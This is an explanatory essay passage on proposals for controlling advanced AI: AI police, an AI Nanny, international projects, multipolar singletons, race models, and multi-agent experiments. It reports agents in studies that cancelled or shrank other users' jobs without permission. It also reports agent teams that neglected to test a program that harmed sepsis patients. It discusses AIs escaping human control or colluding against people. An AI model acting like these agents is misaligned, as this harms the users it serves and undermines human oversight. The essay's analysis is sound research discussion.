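1. A distributed surveillance system with little intelligence enforces a worldwide ban on self-improving AI.
2. A large international project builds an AI from neural networks. Its power comes from extensive knowledge and models of the world more than from flexible reasoning, and it could serve as the brain of the surveillance system.
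3. A network of narrow AIs, each good at particular tasks, acts as AI police against self-improving AIs and other dangers.
4. A highly intelligent Nanny of Goertzel's kind watches the world. Turchin and colleagues regard this as a form of superintelligence, with all the usual problems of control.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green hope for a "Goldilocks" path on which the system is strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for people to control. Such a path exists only if policing AI research takes less intelligence than escaping human control. As better algorithms allow smaller groups to build dangerous AI, the policing system needs to be more capable, while progress in alignment lets people control a more capable system. Unless alignment keeps pace, any system capable enough to police research could be too capable for people to control by the time someone can build it.

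### A Nanny built from narrow AI

In 2018, Turchin explored how a Nanny might arise without artificial general intelligence. Turchin assumed that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so a more limited system has to prevent one. The most likely builder, Turchin thought, was an intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower, either the United States or China, because it would have money, data and secrecy. Superior narrow AI might give the agency a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. The agency could then take control and turn its intelligence tools into a global AI police force.

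Turchin described this takeover as the logical course for a hypothetical rational actor and did not recommend it. The agency would have to confront the whole world without the overwhelming superiority that only superintelligence could guarantee. Its advantage might last no more than a year, and it would have to know its rivals' secret capabilities to be sure it had one. Much of the surveillance would therefore have to exist before the takeover.

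After the takeover, the police would monitor every research centre capable of dangerous work and try to identify offenders before they acted. Turchin modelled this on predictive policing in New Orleans, which used Palantir software to identify potential criminals. Unlike ordinary intelligence agencies, the system would need to have no blind spots. It might not monitor the people who ran it, however, and Turchin warned of a totalitarian government or of corrupt officials who used the system for private gain.

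It is also unclear what the police should look for. Goertzel and Pitt argue that no test separates harmless narrow AI from early general AI clearly enough to base a law on, partly because both can use the same components. A workshop of a dozen experts, held largely to devise tests of progress towards general AI, reached no definitive conclusion. A ban broad enough to catch all dangerous work would also cover a great deal of ordinary software. The narrow-AI Nanny may be easier to control than a superintelligence, but it would make the people in charge of it much harder to restrain than they are now.

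### An international project

Joint ownership might reduce the danger of both war and abuse. Members would have less reason to attack a project they partly controlled. Turchin and colleagues cite the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called for an AI counterpart to CERN, and point to the Human Genome Project and the ITER fusion reactor as examples of very large scientific collaborations.

However, CERN can succeed while other countries run their own accelerators, and it has no power to close them. An AI project meant to prevent all others would need that power, so it would depend on the kind of treaty that advocates of a halt want. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent. It would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union did not accept it. Turchin and colleagues suggest that most countries might join peacefully and then bring in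 any remaining "rogue states" by force, but using force would restore part of the danger of war.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green also expected an internationally built Nanny to be "rather safe" for technical reasons. They thought its opaque neural networks would keep it from improving itself and its enormous size would keep it from leaking onto the internet. Neither protection now looks reliable. An AI does not need to understand its own network to help researchers train a better one, and companies already publish very large models for anyone to download.

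Goertzel and Pitt also warn that outsiders may seize any closed project, its leaders may be subverted, or a member may defect with its secrets. They have a "strong skepticism about self-appointed elite groups" that claim to know what is best for everyone. A treaty could give a project's leaders more legitimacy than those of a secret agency, but the project would still be vulnerable to theft or a coup.

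### Will anyone lead by enough?

Without worldwide consent, one AI can control the rest only if its developer gets far enough ahead and stays there long enough to act. A developer's position can change quickly. In 2019, Turchin and colleagues wrote that Google led "by a large margin" among "self-improving organizations", companies that create AI and use similar processes to improve their own structure. Although the remark was not strictly about who had the best model, Google had to rush out a rival chatbot after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Anthropic, another competitor, was not founded until 2021.

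Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company could catch up with a paused United States in around six months, which implies a short lead. Independent teams can also reach the same goal at almost the same time. Turchin and colleagues note that the first two applicants for a telephone patent filed within three hours of each other in 1876.

Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. DeepSeek did so with R1, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't take back the copies people have downloaded, and people all over the world could keep improving them. A dominant AI would therefore have to deal with more than a few rival laboratories.

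However, a company may have better AI in private than it has released, and its lead could grow if AI speeds up AI research. If one company doubled its pace and its rivals did not, its lead would grow each year by a year's worth of their progress. A six-month gap would shrink to three months if everyone doubled their pace.

A short lead could still matter a lot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. If that took five years, a six-month lead would equal ten years of progress at the ordinary rate. It is uncertain whether ten years would be enough. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not take over the world, although it had few bombs at first and did not try. A developer would also need time to turn better technology into factories, weapons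 or political control, and its rivals would be advancing quickly too.

At the ordinary rate of progress, a six-month lead looks far too short for one AI to control the rest. A decisive lead would most likely come from faster research inside one company, where outsiders might not notice it in time.

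## Many AIs, human-AI systems and the approaches the authors prefer

If no developer gets far enough ahead to control the rest, several advanced AIs will exist at once. Turchin and colleagues consider whether this could protect people, with each AI helping to keep the others in check.

### A network against rogue AIs

Many AIs together would have far more intelligence than any rogue AI among them, so they should be able to notice and stop an AI that was growing without limit, much as the immune system contains a cancerous cell. These AI police would do much the same job as Goertzel's AI Nanny, which would be a single system.

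Many AIs would also have many different values, so a mistake in one system's goals need not be fatal. Some AIs would probably care about what others neglected. But the authors concede that some might also have goals harmful to people.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green call the resulting order a "multipolar singleton", because many independent powers would negotiate and trade until they could act as one. It has four main conditions:

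- Many superhuman AIs exist.
- They all benefit from cooperation and have a peaceful way to resolve conflicts.
- Their final goals differ, and some of those goals are better for humans than others.
- They find it worthwhile to run AI police together.

The authors add that space is vast, so even very ambitious AIs could expand in different directions without fighting.

The comparison with the immune system is less reassuring than it looks. The cells of a body share nearly all their genes and die together, so healthy cells gain nothing by helping a tumour. Even with these advantages, the immune system often fails, and cancer kills millions of people a year. The AIs in a multipolar singleton would have different goals by design, and some might benefit from helping a rogue AI.

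The number of AIs would depend on the speed of takeoff and the number of teams. A team six months behind the leader would start after the leader had finished if takeoff lasted two months, but when the leader was only a tenth of the way through if it lasted five years. Having more teams also makes it more likely that several will be close together. Turchin and colleagues cited a count of 957 AI companies and put the number of teams at very roughly 100, with about ten large companies doing most of the research. They concluded that several fast takeoffs could already happen at the same time, so nobody needed to create more teams.

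Turchin, Denkenberger and Green expect the outcome to depend heavily on how many AIs there are. Two might settle into a "semi-stable" cold war, and a few dozen might behave like nation-states. Thousands or billions might resemble human society, but only if no single AI were much more capable than a person.

### Openness

Developers could keep their AIs evenly matched by sharing what they know. Turchin and colleagues describe an "open net" of teams that exchange ideas, data and results. No member could get far ahead, and outsiders would miss some of the benefits. A team that stopped sharing would arouse suspicion, as German scientists did in 1939 when they stopped publishing on uranium. But outsiders can read whatever the members publish and give nothing in return. Members could keep their advantage by sharing only with one another, but the net would then no longer be very open.

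Turchin and colleagues report that Bostrom criticised openness because it could accelerate dangerous research, but his main concern in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* is that openness would make the AI race closer. He thinks openness may well speed up AI too, but considers this effect relatively weak. Suppose a team needs six months to build and test its controls after the rest of its AI is ready. If its lead is only three months, it must either skip the work or let a less careful team overtake it. A team whose safety measures make its AI much slower has the same problem.

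Bostrom also doubts that having many AIs would protect people. Systems built from the same published code may share a flaw and fail together. Even if the AIs restrained one another, they might still harm humans. He points out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet.

Bostrom still supports some openness, because it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI and because outside researchers may notice dangers that a project's own staff overlook. He thinks developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals, but he is warier of publishing source code and research when advanced AI is close. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, likewise asks which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Selective openness would help with safety, but it would not keep the teams equally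 capable, which the open net requires.

### The price of a close race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how competition affects safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

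A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by reducing its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth almost *s* − Δ to the runner-up, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

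*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or equivalently *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/*e*, capped at 1, the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of 0.1 and maximum enmity, safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

This is a problem for the many-AI proposal, which depends on teams finishing close together. A small Δ keeps any one team from dominating, but it also leaves the leader little room for precautions. However, the model assumes that only the first AI matters. If the teams expected their AIs to coexist, they would lose less by coming second and have less reason to cut corners on safety. But they would have to believe this before the race ended, when nobody could be sure of it.

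Turchin and colleagues also report that, in the model, fewer teams mean less risk, and that it is best if teams know neither their own capabilities nor anyone else's. The second result is correct, and the first usually is, but they leave out an exception. The table applies the original formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, so skill matters more than skimping on safety when *µ* is high.

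| What teams know | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 6, two teams | *µ* = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

*Chance of disaster*

When skill matters most and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The table also shows that when *µ* is 1, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, which qualifies the authors' warning that openness about capabilities may be dangerous.

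The exception for extra teams probably matters little in practice. AI companies publish test scores and watch one another closely, so the public case seems the most realistic of the three. In that case, extra teams always add to the danger.

### People as part of the system

Turchin and colleagues also consider making people part of the AI. Someone might upload a human mind, improve people's brains with implants or genetic changes, or connect many brains in a network. A company or a state could also gradually become a superintelligent combination of staff and machines. An AI built around a human mind would avoid the usual alignment problem, because there would be one agent rather than two whose goals had to match. But that person's goals might still conflict with everyone else's, so the outcome would depend heavily on who the person was.

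The authors think uploading is still far away, if it is possible at all. Systems that combine people and machines also face what Bostrom calls the "second transition", in which a more powerful AI appears inside the system and can operate without the humans.

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a similar change in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. From around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess has a fixed goal, whereas people in a company also decide its goals. Even so, a company that kept people in every decision could lose to one that did not. Turchin and colleagues conclude that any human-AI system would need AI police to prevent a second transition.

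### Five approaches that might spread safely

The paper ends by naming five local approaches that its authors think are the safest to extend to the whole world. None of them requires the first AI to seize power.

**Comprehensive AI Services** is Eric Drexler's model of superintelligence as many services rather than a single agent pursuing its own goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from the fact that AI systems are products of research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. Automated research would improve the technology faster and faster until AI services could do almost anything, including developing new services. Agents would be one kind of product, but progress would not depend on them. Drexler called this picture "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*.

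Ordinary demand would spread the services, and Turchin and colleagues hope these services could also support worldwide surveillance and AI police. Drexler acknowledges that they could help bad actors, or help someone build a dangerous general agent, but he argues that such agents offer "no compelling value" over services.

Gwern disagrees, arguing that agents are worth more because they save people work. If a human overseer takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, better software can at most double the speed. He argues that agents also learn better because they can choose which data to study and which experiments to run. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them act more like agents, and that companies want this because their users do.

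Market evidence so far supports Gwern's view. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection by the newsletter SemiAnalysis that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would write more than 20% of the public code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026. It also notes that several people's agents can add items to one shared food order on DoorDash. These examples suggest that people want AI that acts on their behalf, so demand alone is unlikely to keep AI services passive. They do not refute Drexler's model, which allows for agents that perform limited tasks, and an assistant that orders dinner is still very different from a system with ambitions of its own.

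**Uploads or models of human minds** could provide many AIs of limited ability, which might serve as AI police. Once an upload or model existed, it would be cheap to copy, and employers would have an obvious reason to use it. But the technology may arrive too late, and brain research could help someone build a brain-like AI before anyone could make a faithful copy of a person.

The authors consider **self-improving organisations**, which use AI to improve the way they work, the most plausible route to a mild form of superintelligence. These organisations would spread through commercial success, as companies copied whatever worked for their rivals. The same competition could push people out of decision-making. An organisation that improved much faster than the rest could also become the single dominant power that the authors hoped to avoid.

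**"Mind-bricks"** would be cheap, pre-trained AIs with limited abilities and built-in safety measures, sold as hardware or through the cloud. If they met nearly all of customers' needs, few people would have an economic reason to build anything more dangerous. But they would not satisfy armies or research laboratories that wanted more capable AIs. Owners might also remove the safeguards, and a flaw in a popular model would be present in every copy.

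**AI safety as a service** would resemble the antivirus industry. Specialists would sell proven alignment methods and adapt them to each customer's system. The service would spread because it was profitable, and customers would get help as well as instructions. But customers would pay mainly to protect themselves, so they might not buy enough to protect everyone else, and destructive owners would remain a problem. Antivirus companies can also learn from a virus's first victims, but the first attack by a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

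Markets could spread most of these approaches without a treaty, but not to people who refuse to buy. Turchin and colleagues therefore rely on AI police to deal with those people in three of the five approaches: Comprehensive AI Services, uploads and mind-bricks.

### Do AIs keep one another in check?

Researchers have begun to study groups of today's AI agents, though nobody can yet test a network of superintelligences. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models.

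In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to either miss more cases or exceed the cost limit.

More capable models did not reliably make teams safer. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But in a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

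Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the news results less well.

The attempted remedies are more directly relevant to AI police. Srinivasan and colleagues had agents review one another's work, and in some versions told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Neither kind of review reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy in these tests combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it.

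The agents in that study at least shared a goal, whereas Paliskara and colleagues gave each agent a different user to serve. They tested five models in 77 scenarios, in which the users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. For comparison, they also had a single coordinator serve all the users.

The teams generally did worse than the coordinator. When researchers shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

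In the clinic, rules telling agents to book urgent patients promptly and act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from checking out until they had read their messages. With this rule, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran them without it. Separate agents can therefore work well together, but somebody has to design the rules and enforce them. It is unclear who would do this among rival superintelligences.

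Similar agents can also make the same mistake together. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between two services. They wasted less capacity when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. This supports the authors' preference for variety and Bostrom's warning about networks of near-identical AIs.

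These experiments are only indirect evidence about superintelligences. None of the teams had to catch a rogue agent, and the agents in *Aligning AI Teams* were all copies of one model. Much more capable AIs might negotiate better and monitor one another more closely. They might also be better at colluding against people, although Drexler considers collusion fragile and easy to disrupt. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that a group of safe AIs is automatically safe. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise says that a group may lack its members' safety properties and have dangerous abilities that none of them has alone.

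AI police would have to stop every rogue in time as well as find it. Bostrom imagines a cheap engineered microbe that would devastate the natural environment and be prohibitively expensive to protect against. If many independent groups could make one, somebody eventually would. A network's greater intelligence would not help much if defence were that much harder than attack.

Some early evidence from software suggests that attackers also benefit from using several AIs. Zhu and colleagues (2024), whose work Srinivasan and colleagues cite, found that teams of AI agents exploited real "zero-day" flaws, which have no fix yet, substantially more often than single agents did. Jones and colleagues (2025) showed that attackers can combine individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither model does reliably alone.

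Defenders can use teams of agents too, and AI may learn to write and test repairs as quickly as it finds flaws. Defenders also gain if they get the best AI first. But somebody still has to install each repair on the machines that need it, and an attacker may need only one machine that nobody has updated.
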